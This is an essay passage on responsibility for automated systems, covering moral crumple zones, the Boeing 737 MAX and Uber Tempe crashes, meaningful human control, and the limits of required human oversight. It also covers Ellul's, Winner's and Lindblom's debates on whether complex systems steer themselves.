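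In 2022, Peter Königs asked defenders of the gap to explain exactly when it occurs and why it would matter. He did not think a gap would necessarily have bad consequences. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome. If a hospital has one bed and two patients who need it equally, for example, any choice leaves someone with a serious complaint, and it may be a relief if no doctor has to take the blame.

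The sceptics are right that there is usually someone to question even when a machine is unpredictable. But Tigard's flexibility has a drawback, since withdrawing a faulty machine is not the same as blaming someone, and an injured person may want an apology from somebody who did wrong. Accepting "the software learned it by itself" as an excuse is also dangerous in practice, because companies would then have less reason to test their products. Compensation rules can remove much of that danger by making companies pay whether or not they are to blame.

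### When blame falls on the nearest person

While Matthias worried that nobody would be to blame, Elish worries more that the wrong person will be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

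Elish takes examples from two accidents that are also standard cases of operators losing track of a process. Less than two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error. After the crash of Air France 447, news reports in the United States focused on the pilots, and some mentioned only near the end that Airbus had already begun to replace the airspeed probes.

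Official rules can also direct blame toward the human operator. Under American aviation law, the pilot in command is directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer handles. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it leaves the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot has that time and the handover still fails, this standard attributes the failure to the pilot.

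The Therac-25 shows that operators do not always take the blame. Its operators could learn of the overdoses only from patients who complained of pain, and by the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had already traced them to the software. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which the operator knew that something was wrong.

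Her evidence consists of a few well-known accidents and the headlines about them, so it doesn't show how often operators take undeserved blame. The term "crumple zone" is also easy to overuse. It fits a blamed operator only if the operator had little control and people with more control escaped blame.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019.

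Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). If a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could push the nose down again.

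The sensor gave false readings on both flights. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to his co-pilot, who countered it less strongly and lost control of the aircraft.

The Lion Air pilots probably did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. Boeing expected any crew to recognise the symptoms as a "runaway stabiliser", a known emergency in which the tail moves on its own and the pilots cut the power to its motor, and to react within about four seconds. But a US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also had a commercial reason to say little about MCAS. It had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could fly the MAX without simulator training, and describing a new system might have led the regulator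 to require that training.

The pilots had some control. A day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, cut the power to the motor and completed the flight, but they had help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit. After the crash, Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told all MAX pilots to use this procedure. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

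At first, many critics blamed the crews. In May 2019 Sam Graves, a US congressman, said that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. Later investigations paid more attention to the company and the regulator. Indonesia's final report named nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, reliance on a single sensor and mistakes in maintenance. The House committee also criticised Boeing's secrecy and the FAA, which had let Boeing employees do much of the safety approval on its behalf. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

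Investigators still disagree about the pilots' share of the blame. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their final report, while the American and French accident bureaus objected that the report included too little about how the crew had handled the emergency.

In the civil cases, Boeing accepted liability in 2021 for compensating the families of those who died in Ethiopia, but the criminal cases have produced no convictions. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to postpone prosecution for conspiracy to defraud the United States, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, Mark Forkner, but a jury acquitted him in March 2022. In 2024 prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement. The company offered to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. The Justice Department then agreed to drop the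 case in return for a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he thought the agreement did too little to hold Boeing to account, and some of the victims' families appealed.

The pilots were therefore a moral crumple zone only for a while. A second crash so soon after the first made it hard to believe that the crews were the main problem, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. Most of the blame then moved to the company as a whole, and no individual went to prison.

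### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The NTSB, the safety board that also investigated the John S. McCain collision, published its findings in November 2019. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact and roughly 110 metres away. But the software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement each time. It had no category for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

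Uber's software detected a likely crash only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay emergency braking for one second, because false alarms might make the car brake needlessly. The Volvo's built-in emergency braking would probably have helped, but Uber had disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving.

Vasquez was looking down for most of the last six seconds. According to police, her phone was streaming a television talent show, though her lawyers said she was only listening. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid or soften the collision. It said Uber had contributed through weak safety procedures, poor supervision of drivers and a failure to guard against their complacency. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked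 the video of its drivers. The board also mentioned the state's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on terms it did not disclose.

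Elish published her article before most of this happened, but she warned that the safety driver might face charges. Her concept fits the case in that Vasquez was the only person convicted, although other people had chosen the software, disabled the brakes and removed the second driver. It fits less well because Vasquez could have put away her phone, so she had more control over the outcome than the Lion Air pilots did. She seems to have been both partly to blame and a convenient person to prosecute.

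She was also much easier to prosecute. A prosecutor could show what she was doing in the last six seconds, but convicting someone at Uber would have required proving that a particular person's part in several decisions was criminally careless. The problem of many hands can thus create a moral crumple zone, because the operator is often the only person whose contribution is easy to isolate.

### Tracking and tracing

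Designers could try to ensure beforehand that somebody has enough control to be answerable, rather than look for someone to blame afterwards. This is the aim of meaningful human control, a term the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. According to Liu and Xu, the term still has no universally accepted definition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give one of the most detailed definitions. They base it on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to decisions that people make through machines, and set two conditions.

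The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, even if the circumstances change. They give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed accurate, but it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. If 95 of 100 wolf photographs show snow and 95 of 100 husky photographs do not, a program that looks only for snow will get 95 per cent right, but it will call every husky in the snow a wolf. Good test results therefore don't prove that a system satisfies this condition.

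The second condition, "tracing", requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an autonomous weapon whose programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only one of the two requirements, so there is a responsibility gap.

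The 737 MAX resembles this example. MCAS failed the tracking condition because it followed a faulty sensor instead of the aircraft's actual angle, and it kept acting against pilots who were plainly trying to climb. The pilots knew they were responsible for the flight but did not know about MCAS. Many who did know about it assumed the pilots would deal with any failure. In Tempe, the software failed to track the most important fact, that a person was in the road.

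A system can meet both conditions without anyone approving each action. If a city keeps driverless cars in separate lanes, the cars can satisfy the tracking condition even if they cannot deal with cyclists. Conversely, someone who merely presses a button whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but does not have meaningful control. Meaningful control also does not guarantee good behaviour, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has control of it and is to blame.

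The definition leaves open the hardest choices, which are whose reasons are relevant and how often the system must respond correctly to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge this and think the answers depend on the setting, so a care robot, for example, should respond to signs of distress more reliably than a robot in a shop. Their conditions are therefore most useful as questions for designers, but a court or regulator would need something more exact.

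### Does a required overseer restore control?

Legislators often require a person to oversee the machine. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

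These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a law that took effect in July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

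Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) compares the assumptions behind 41 human oversight policies with the research. Green found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They often can't tell when an algorithm's advice is wrong, and they may override good advice or follow bad advice. He also thought these policies could do harm by making a flawed algorithm look acceptable and shifting responsibility to the overseer. He would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that their oversight plan works.

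Green's evidence is mainly about officials who receive advice on individual cases, so it applies less directly to an operator with a stop button. Article 14 addresses part of his criticism by placing duties on developers as well as overseers. But it describes what overseers should be able to do without setting a minimum for how many errors they must catch. It also calls for developers to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the machine, although experiments have found that telling people about this tendency does not reduce it.

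Research on how people supervise machines suggests that oversight is least effective when a machine is reliable enough that people stop checking it carefully but still makes too many mistakes to go unchecked. Suppose a program makes 10 mistakes in 100 cases and alert reviewers catch 8 of them, so 2 get through. An improved version makes only 3 mistakes, but the reviewers now trust it and catch none, so the better program produces a worse result. If a later version makes only 1 mistake, fewer get through than with the original program, even if nobody checks.

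In high-stakes work, the worst choice is a fairly reliable machine with a person whose only job is to notice its rare mistakes. An organisation can avoid this by giving the machine only the parts of the work it does more reliably than people, and giving people whole tasks instead of a screen to watch. It can also use a plainly imperfect program as a second opinion if the program has information that people lack, because its users will keep thinking for themselves. Or it can wait for a better machine.

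New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for treatment after injuries, planned a system in 2018 that followed the first of these approaches. The corporation receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96 per cent of them. The software would approve simple claims, such as a cut that needed stitches, and pass the rest to staff. It could not reject any claims. Some mistaken approvals would probably get through, but they would cost the corporation money rather than deprive an injured person of treatment. The staff would have real decisions to make, and a person would be answerable for every refusal.

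Adding overseers is a less reliable safeguard than it seems. For some uses of remote face recognition, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Two checkers are much safer than one only if their errors are independent, and people tend to make less effort when they share a task. Suppose a careful checker working alone wrongly confirms one false match in 10. If the first of two checkers relaxes and wrongly confirms two in 10, and the second copies the first, the pair confirms twice as many false matches as the one working alone.

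Making overseers answer for their work may help. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people who had to account for their accuracy or overall performance were less likely to make errors by relying on a machine. Later reviewers thought this evidence inconclusive. Even if the finding is right, it supports holding people accountable only for mistakes they can catch. Having to explain herself might have persuaded Vasquez to put down her phone, but the Lion Air pilots could not have learned that way about a system missing from their manual.

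## Can a complex system steer itself?

A system steers itself if it keeps or changes its course through its own feedback, without a person or group directing the whole. People often conclude that a large organisation steers itself when they cannot find anyone accountable for what it has done. But people describe four different situations this way, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

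| Situation | Example | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| The system has no direction | A crowd milling about in a square | Its course shows no lasting tendency, and it does not return to a course after a disturbance |
| It holds a goal that people set | A thermostat | It corrects disturbances, and it changes course when someone changes the setting |
| Its course results from many separate choices | The price of bread | The participants' own aims explain the course, nobody aimed at the overall result, and new rules or incentives change it |
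| It pursues ends of its own | An animal looking for food | It finds new ways to the same end when people block the old ones, and nothing simpler explains this |

The last situation, in which a system has ends of its own, is by far the hardest to establish. When a landslide blocks a river, the water takes a new route to the sea, but gravity explains this, and nobody thinks the river has a purpose. What a company or an army does can usually be explained more simply by the aims of the people in it. Anyone who thinks the organisation has ends of its own has to show that these aims, and the ways in which people's choices combine, do not explain what it does.

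### Ellul's autonomous technique

The French sociologist and theologian Jacques Ellul came close to claiming that a complex system can steer itself. His book *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English ten years later, is about "technique". *The Sociology of Technique*, a chapter on his work, explains this as the rational methods that organisations develop to reach their goals as efficiently as possible. Ellul's own definition, as quoted in P2P Foundation's *Technological Society*, covers such methods "in every field of human activity", so a filing system or an advertising campaign is technique as much as a steam engine is.

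Ellul thought technique had become autonomous. People begin with a purpose, such as health or prosperity, but soon take it for granted and put their effort into finding better means. They also develop ways to measure which method works best, and after that it seems irrational to choose any other. The person in charge then merely records the result of the comparison, which a machine could do as well. Ellul concluded that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy".

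The weak point in Ellul's argument is the idea that measurement leaves nothing to choose. Suppose a hospital can treat 60 patients a day with one schedule and 50 with another, but treatment fails for 15 of the 60 and only 2 of the 50. The busier schedule treats more patients but cures fewer (45 against 48), so somebody has to decide whether to measure efficiency by treatments or cures. Ellul could answer that managers will count treatments because these are easier to count, and he may often be right, but managers who notice this habit can break it.

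Some scholars still defend the strong claim. Lovasz (2023), in *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology*, argues that technology is a self-referential system, autonomous from both human beings and the other systems that make up society. He draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that fields such as law and the economy each operate by their own distinctions. A court, for example, decides whether something is legal, not whether it is profitable. But a system can operate by its own distinctions without having aims. Chess has no aims of its own, even though its rules alone determine which moves are legal.

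### How far Winner follows Ellul

Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) adopts many of Ellul's observations but not his boldest conclusion. In the seventh chapter, Winner notes that Ellul writes as if technique had a soul, and that Ellul means this as more than a metaphor. Winner compares the idea to the human soul as a sceptic might see it, as a word for what science has not yet explained about people. They need the word less as they learn more. He thinks "autonomous technology" likewise fills a gap between the complicated systems people live with and their ability to understand them.

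Earlier in the book, Winner had rejected the picture of a car that drives itself. There is somebody at the wheel, he wrote, but the relationship between the driver and the car is not what people expect. He also disagreed with Ellul's forecast that the state would end up controlling every large technical system. He thought the organisations running railways, oil supplies or weapons programmes would be strong enough to resist state control.

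He does not fully side with the sceptics, though. At the end of the chapter he says that the difference between seeming and being autonomous sometimes disappears, and that faith in human control of technology then looks like the irrational belief. This is an overstatement, because he gives no example of a system whose behaviour cannot be explained by people's aims. His evidence better supports the more modest claim that people can keep formal command of a system while their ability to guide it shrinks.

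### Fitting the ends to the means

Winner's main evidence for this claim is reverse adaptation, the adjustment of ends to suit the available means. One of his examples is the American college entrance examination. A computer could mark only answers given by filling in squares on a sheet, so the examination measured what students could show in that way. Schools then taught what the examination measured, although nobody had decided that writing mattered less. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned it that schools would not value writing if the test did not require it.

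Organisations can do something similar on purpose. After the Moon landings achieved the goal for which the government had built up NASA, the agency proposed new ones, including a space shuttle and trips to Mars. Winner thought the underlying argument was always that the country should not break up such a fine team. He also described power companies that spent millions advertising luxury appliances while warning of an energy shortage. In his view, large systems also shape the laws that are supposed to regulate them, and their managers sometimes discover a threat or a shortage that only further growth can meet.

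Reverse adaptation is a loss of control, because a ministry that can only choose goals to suit its existing equipment is less able to revise those goals.

But the examples do not show that NASA or a power company had goals of its own. Engineers wanted to keep their jobs, contractors wanted orders, and towns wanted the wages, which is enough to explain why an agency looks for a new mission. Outsiders could also refuse to support a project. Winner's cases include the American supersonic airliner, but Congress had stopped funding it in 1971. NASA got its shuttle, but its share of federal spending fell from over 4 per cent in the mid-1960s to about 1 per cent ten years later. Winner himself says that the pattern is not universal. It is best treated as a pressure that is strong when the people who benefit are well organised and those who pay are not.

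### No need for a helmsman

Winner assumed that it is bad for nobody to direct the whole system, but an old and powerful argument holds that it may be good. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), the Scottish economist Adam Smith wrote that a man who seeks only his own gain often does more for society than if he had meant to help it, as though an invisible hand had led him.

A market's price mechanism is a control loop with no controller. Suppose that at a price of *p* pounds a sack, farmers bring 20*p* sacks of potatoes to a weekly market and buyers want 120 − 10*p*. At £5, the farmers bring 100 sacks and the buyers take 70. With 30 sacks unsold, some farmers cut their price. At £4, the farmers bring 80 sacks, the buyers want 80, and nobody has a reason to change. If a new factory brings more buyers to the town, the price rises and farmers bring more potatoes, even though no official has counted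 the new buyers.

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom made a similar case for government in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He imagined an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. In theory, the administrator should rank everything society values, list every possible policy and calculate which one achieves most. No one can do this. A real administrator looks for a way to keep prices level, perhaps without causing too many job losses, and leaves out most other values.

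An agency's neglect of some interests would be alarming if it alone made policy. *Relevance as Well as Realism* (2012) reproduces the middle part of Lindblom's essay, where he answers that what one agency neglects may be the main concern of another, so nearly every interest has its "watchdog". The watchdog can repair damage after it happens or anticipate and prevent it. In his example, no part of the United States government had an overview of income distribution. Farm groups, unions, school boards, tax authorities and housing agencies each pressed their own case, and a policy emerged from their adjustments to one another. He thought this process would often take account of more interests than a single central office could.

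This argument depends on small steps, because if each agency changes its policy only slightly, the others can predict and correct the effects. *Assessing incrementalism* stresses that in Lindblom's account, officials never finish making a policy but keep comparing and revising it.

According to *Incrementalism* (Bendor, 2015), the case against comprehensive planning in Lindblom's essay has held up well, and several rules of thumb from the strategy he recommended are thriving, but the full strategy has almost disappeared. *Lindblom's lament* points out that governments often don't make even small changes, which Lindblom largely neglected.

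If Smith and Lindblom are right, a system that nobody steers can still serve people well, perhaps better than one with a single person in charge. Neither claimed more than that. Smith wrote only that private gain "frequently" serves society. Lindblom admitted that not every interest has a watchdog strong enough to protect it, and that one agency might destroy something valuable before another could act.

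### When the correction comes too late

Winner asked whether this process stops producing good results once a system becomes too complex or changes too fast. He suspected that the invisible hand had a harmful counterpart, and pointed to modern cities, where each new road or building is meant to improve things but together they may produce congestion and decay.

The potato market shows that the answer can be yes, even when everyone acts sensibly. Suppose the numbers stay the same but apply to a yearly crop, and farmers decide how much to plant by looking at this year's price. The balance is still at £4 and 80 sacks. After a slightly poor harvest pushes the price up to £4.50, this happens:

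| Year | Price this year | Sacks farmers plant for next year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4.50 | 90 |
| 2 | £3.00 | 60 |
| 3 | £6.00 | 120 |
| 4 | £0 | 0 |

Each year the price misses £4 by twice as much as the year before, on the opposite side. The same response to price that steadied the weekly market now arrives a year late and overshoots. Economists call this a cobweb, after the shape it makes on a graph. If the farmers reacted less strongly, planting 60 + 5*p* sacks, each miss would be half as large as the last and the market would settle despite the delay. Real farmers would also notice the pattern, or store some of the crop. Mutual adjustment can therefore work despite complexity and delay, depending on how late and how strong the correction is.

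Lindblom's watchdogs face a similar limit. Suppose a roads department drains 1 per cent of a marsh each year, and a conservation agency takes five years to notice, gather evidence and stop the work. The marsh loses 5 per cent. If the department drains 20 per cent a year, the marsh is gone by the time the agency acts. The agency is just as capable in the second case, but the steps are too big for it to correct in time.

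Even small steps can go wrong if each official compares a proposal only with the present policy. This is how NASA's engineers came to accept more and more damage to the shuttle's seals. Mutual adjustment guards against this only when some other group has a reason to object and the power to be heard.

Large organisations can also escape the adjustment. Winner, drawing on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, observed that big firms avoid the market by buying up their suppliers, dictating prices to smaller companies, or signing long contracts. Lindblom himself became more doubtful, and in *Politics and Markets* (1977) he argued that business has a privileged position in democracies because governments depend on it for jobs and growth.

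### Arendt's rule by nobody

People who deal with a government office often feel that nobody is in charge of it, even though it has rules, goals and a chain of command. In *On Violence* (1970), the political theorist Hannah Arendt described bureaucracy as rule by nobody and called it the most tyrannical form of rule, because no one is left to answer for what happens.

Suppose a town hall refuses a widow's application for a pension. The clerk is applying a rule, the clerk's manager has no power to waive it, and the legislators who wrote it have retired. The widow can find nobody who decided against her, but as Arendt warned in *The Human Condition* (1958), rule by nobody is not the same as no rule. The office still follows the goal that the legislators set, much as a thermostat holds the temperature chosen by someone who has left the building. A new law would change what the clerk does the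 next day.

Hannah Arendt did not think complex systems excuse the people in them. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, told a court in Jerusalem in 1961 that he had been only a small cog. Arendt, who reported on the trial, replied that a court turns cogs back into human beings. Someone who can refuse, resign or work slowly is a participant, and their choices help explain the result.

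Winner used the American bombing of North Vietnam to show how an organisation can keep its power to act while losing sight of what its actions achieve. In the summer of 1966, analysts at a defence research institute reported that the bombing had produced no measurable direct effect on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South. The armed forces had counted the bridges, roads and railway lines they destroyed and evaluated the war in the South separately, but nobody systematically compared the two. The analysts saw no firm basis for saying that any feasible amount of bombing would work. They then recommended a barrier of sensors and weapons, though they expected the enemy to overcome it in time.

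The sensing part of the control loop had broken down, and people kept turning to more equipment even after they discovered this. But people could still steer. President Lyndon Johnson stopped the bombing of North Vietnam in November 1968, and Richard Nixon resumed it on a large scale in 1972.

### The Kaiser and the trains, 1 August 1914

Winner's most striking example of a system that seemed to escape its ruler is the German mobilisation at the start of the First World War. The General Staff had planned for years to fight a war on two fronts by defeating France quickly, through Belgium, before turning on Russia. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II signed an order to mobilise according to these plans, beginning on 2 August (German History in Documents and Images, *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*).

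That same day the Kaiser's ambassador in London reported that Britain would guarantee France's neutrality. The British foreign secretary had said no such thing, but the Kaiser was delighted. According to HistoryNet, he told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, that they could now simply march the whole army east. Moltke refused. *Railroads During Mobilization-5* reports that he said the result would be a disorganised mass of armed men in the east without proper food or supplies.

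Moltke had a point, given the scale of the operation. The historian Barbara Tuchman, on whom Winner relied, wrote that a single army corps needed 140 trains, and as many again for its supplies. The 40 corps therefore needed over 11,000 trains, all running to a timetable that had taken a year to prepare. The Kaiser knew how to start this process but not how to change it, and Winner concluded that even an emperor could not stop the system.

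But the Kaiser did stop part of the advance, ordering German troops not to enter Luxembourg until he had heard from his cousin, King George V. When the king's telegram made clear there had been a misunderstanding, the Kaiser told Moltke, "Now you can do what you want," according to Historydraft's *Wrong Information*. The advance went ahead because the Kaiser no longer had a reason to halt it.

The army could perhaps have gone east as well. Weapons and Warfare reports that General Hermann von Staab, who had headed the railway division, later disputed Moltke's claim and published a book detailing a contingency plan. According to Tuchman, Staab calculated that the railways could have had four of the seven German armies in the east by 15 August. This is good evidence that Moltke exaggerated, but it does not prove that the plan would have worked, since Staab was defending his department's reputation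 years later and nobody ever tried the plan. He also did not claim that the railways could have moved the whole army east, which is what the Kaiser had demanded.

Much of the timetable's rigidity came from earlier decisions by the few officers who wrote it. The General Staff had kept an alternative plan for sending most of the army east until 1913, when Moltke stopped updating it. He and his staff also told the government little about the remaining plan and its consequences. *Railroads During Mobilization-5* says that the Chancellor learned only on 1 August how little room that plan left for diplomacy.

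Austria-Hungary had similar trouble. One group of its forces, the B Echelon, was on its way to the Serbian front when Russia became the greater danger. The railway office insisted that most of it had to travel to the Balkans first, although only 31 trains had left in that direction on 30 July. *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg monarchy's part in the war, blames the planners, who had adjusted the railway plans since 1908 but never fundamentally rewritten them.

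The generals also had their own aims. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, says they made their demands because they wanted to fight while Germany could still hope to win. In a memorandum of 29 July, reproduced in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Moltke told the Chancellor that Germany's military position was worsening daily as its neighbours prepared. When the order to mobilise came, according to Mombauer, men at the War Ministry shook hands in the corridors and congratulated each other. Their behaviour does not suggest that the military system was acting against their will.

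### Replacing the people in charge

One way to test such claims is to imagine that other people had been in charge, or the same people with different aims, and ask whether the outcome would have changed. A building stays at the same temperature if a new caretaker leaves the thermostat alone, but it cools if the caretaker wants it cooler and turns the thermostat down. People therefore steer an outcome if it changes with their aims, even if it stays the same when only the people change. In a market, a single participant with new aims usually changes little, but the result changes if everyone's aims or the rules change. It would be reasonable to suspect that a system had ends of its own only if new people, new aims and new rules all made no difference.

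Moltke would probably have given another emperor the same answer in 1914, so the Kaiser had less control than his title implied. But a chief of staff who wanted to keep the war in the east could have maintained the eastern plan and told the Chancellor about it. The outcome depended on the aims of the General Staff and also on those of the other powers, because each government's preparations gave its neighbours a reason to hurry. This pressure to hurry was more like a market than a runaway machine, since it came from many choices and nobody could end it alone.

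The unexpected death of a national leader provides a rough test of whether individuals steer a country. In a study published in 2005, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken looked at 57 leaders who had died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Since the timing of these deaths had nothing to do with the state of the economy, any later shift in growth was likely to be due to the change of leader. They found that growth did shift, most strongly in autocracies, with little sign of an effect in democracies. Democracies may still be steered, because a new leader there often belongs to the same party, answers to the same voters and works under the same laws, so the study mostly measured the effect of changing the person while the aims stayed the same.

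Winner also applied the test to a case where the aims changed. He argued that whoever controls a modern industrial society, capitalist or worker, must take roughly the same steps to keep its technical systems running. His main example is the Russian Revolution. Just before taking power in 1917, Lenin imagined that all citizens would take turns running the state. By 1918 he was urging the new government to adopt the methods of the American engineer Frederick Taylor, who had analysed and prescribed each motion of a worker's job. The Soviet Union built up its industry and army, but the workers never got to run the factories, which kept their hierarchy and specialised jobs after the owners had gone.

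This is Winner's best evidence, but it shows less than he wanted. Civil war and economic collapse would have pushed almost any government towards strict discipline, and Winner agreed that explaining all Soviet policy by technology would be absurd. Lenin also chose Taylor's methods over the objections of other Bolsheviks. Much also changed, as the state took over the factories, planners replaced most markets, and the country made fewer consumer goods and more steel and weapons than its citizens would probably have bought. The organisation of work within a large factory survived new rulers with new aims, but the factory's ownership and the choice of what to produce did not.

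The result of the test therefore depends on which outcome one asks about and how different the replacements are. If a board replaces a chief executive with a deputy who has spent 20 years learning to think the same way, an unchanged company proves very little. Unchanged results also do not show that nobody could have acted differently. For example, a new director could restore human checks at one of two competing insurance firms and lose the job when customers left for the cheaper rival. A law that bound both firms would change the outcome, so neither firm has goals of its own.

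### Who chooses and who profits

Many scholars who study how societies shape technology think that talk of autonomous systems is inaccurate and, worse, hides the people who made the choices and gained from them. Winner quotes the industrial economist Seymour Melman, who wrote about the American arms industry that people may be captives, "but only of other men". Voters who believe that a weapons system has its own momentum won't ask who ordered it.

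The American historian David Noble gave a detailed example in *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, engineers had two ways of automating the machines that cut metal parts. In one, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it could then repeat. In the other, programmers in an office wrote the instructions as numbers. The US Air Force paid for the development of the numerical method, which became the standard. Noble argued that managers preferred it partly because it took decisions away from the machinists. By the 1980s the numerical method looked like the natural course of technical progress, but people had chosen it over an alternative, knowing whom each would favour.

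The replacement test at least partly supports Noble. A machinists' cooperative might well have chosen the recording method for ordinary work. But the Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, which were hard to make by hand in the first place, so different managers with the same orders might still have needed the numerical method for those parts.

The objection works against Ellul's strongest claim, because it is misleading to say that technique chose when an investigator can name the people who rejected an alternative. But it does not refute Winner's more modest claim, because people can profit from a system without steering it. A landlord whose rents go up when a railway station opens nearby has gained from the railway without having had any say in its route. In a 1993 essay, Winner made the related complaint that scholars who studied the groups behind a design paid too little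 attention to the people who had no voice in it, and to what happened once the technology was in use. The people who chose numerical control may have had a clear purpose in 1950 and still been unable to undo its effects 30 years later, when factories had bought the machines and fewer young people were learning the machinist's trade.

The two kinds of explanation answer different questions, which is the best reply to the objection. Naming the people who chose and profited shows who might have acted differently and who may be accountable to others, but it does not show that removing them now would change anything. If an insurer drops its human checks because its rivals have, its directors still made that choice and profited from it. But if a campaign replaces them and leaves the rules unchanged, their successors will probably do the same.

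## The feeling that no one is in charge

People can feel that nobody is in charge of a system whether or not that is true, so the feeling needs its own explanation. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," and then, "It's going to evolve." The first remark is about himself and the second is about the technology, and someone can be right about only one of them. A truck driver may have no influence over AI while a few companies have a great deal.

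### Too many connections to grasp, or none to see

Winner traced the feeling partly to ignorance. Scientific knowledge keeps growing, but each person can learn only so much, so any one person understands a shrinking share of it. He distinguished two kinds of complexity that baffle people.

A society has manifest complexity when it has so many parts and connections that nobody can form a picture of the whole. For example, a patient who deals with a family doctor, three specialists, an insurer and a pharmacy can see that they all affect one another but may have no idea how. People cope by trusting that the specialists know their jobs. Winner thought this trust was closer to religious faith than to scientific understanding.

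Electronic equipment hides the complexity of the connections inside it. Winner's examples include banking and travel reservations, which staff once handled face to face or on paper. If the patient's insurer replaces its claims clerks with a program, the program may check the same records and apply the same rules, but the patient now sees only the word "approved" or "refused".

Winner compared people facing either kind of complexity to a newborn who cannot yet make sense of what it sees, except that the newborn eventually learns. But the two kinds probably feel different. Manifest complexity is tiring every day, while concealed complexity feels easy until something fails and there is nobody to ask, and then it becomes alarming.

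One objection is that users don't need to understand what they use. A passenger can fly without knowing how an airline works, which leaves more time for other things. Winner replied that such people are busy but passive, because they do a great deal with their machines but have no say in how the machines are designed or run, or in what they produce. He thought even the consumer campaigners of his day mostly wanted products so good that nobody would have to care how they were made.

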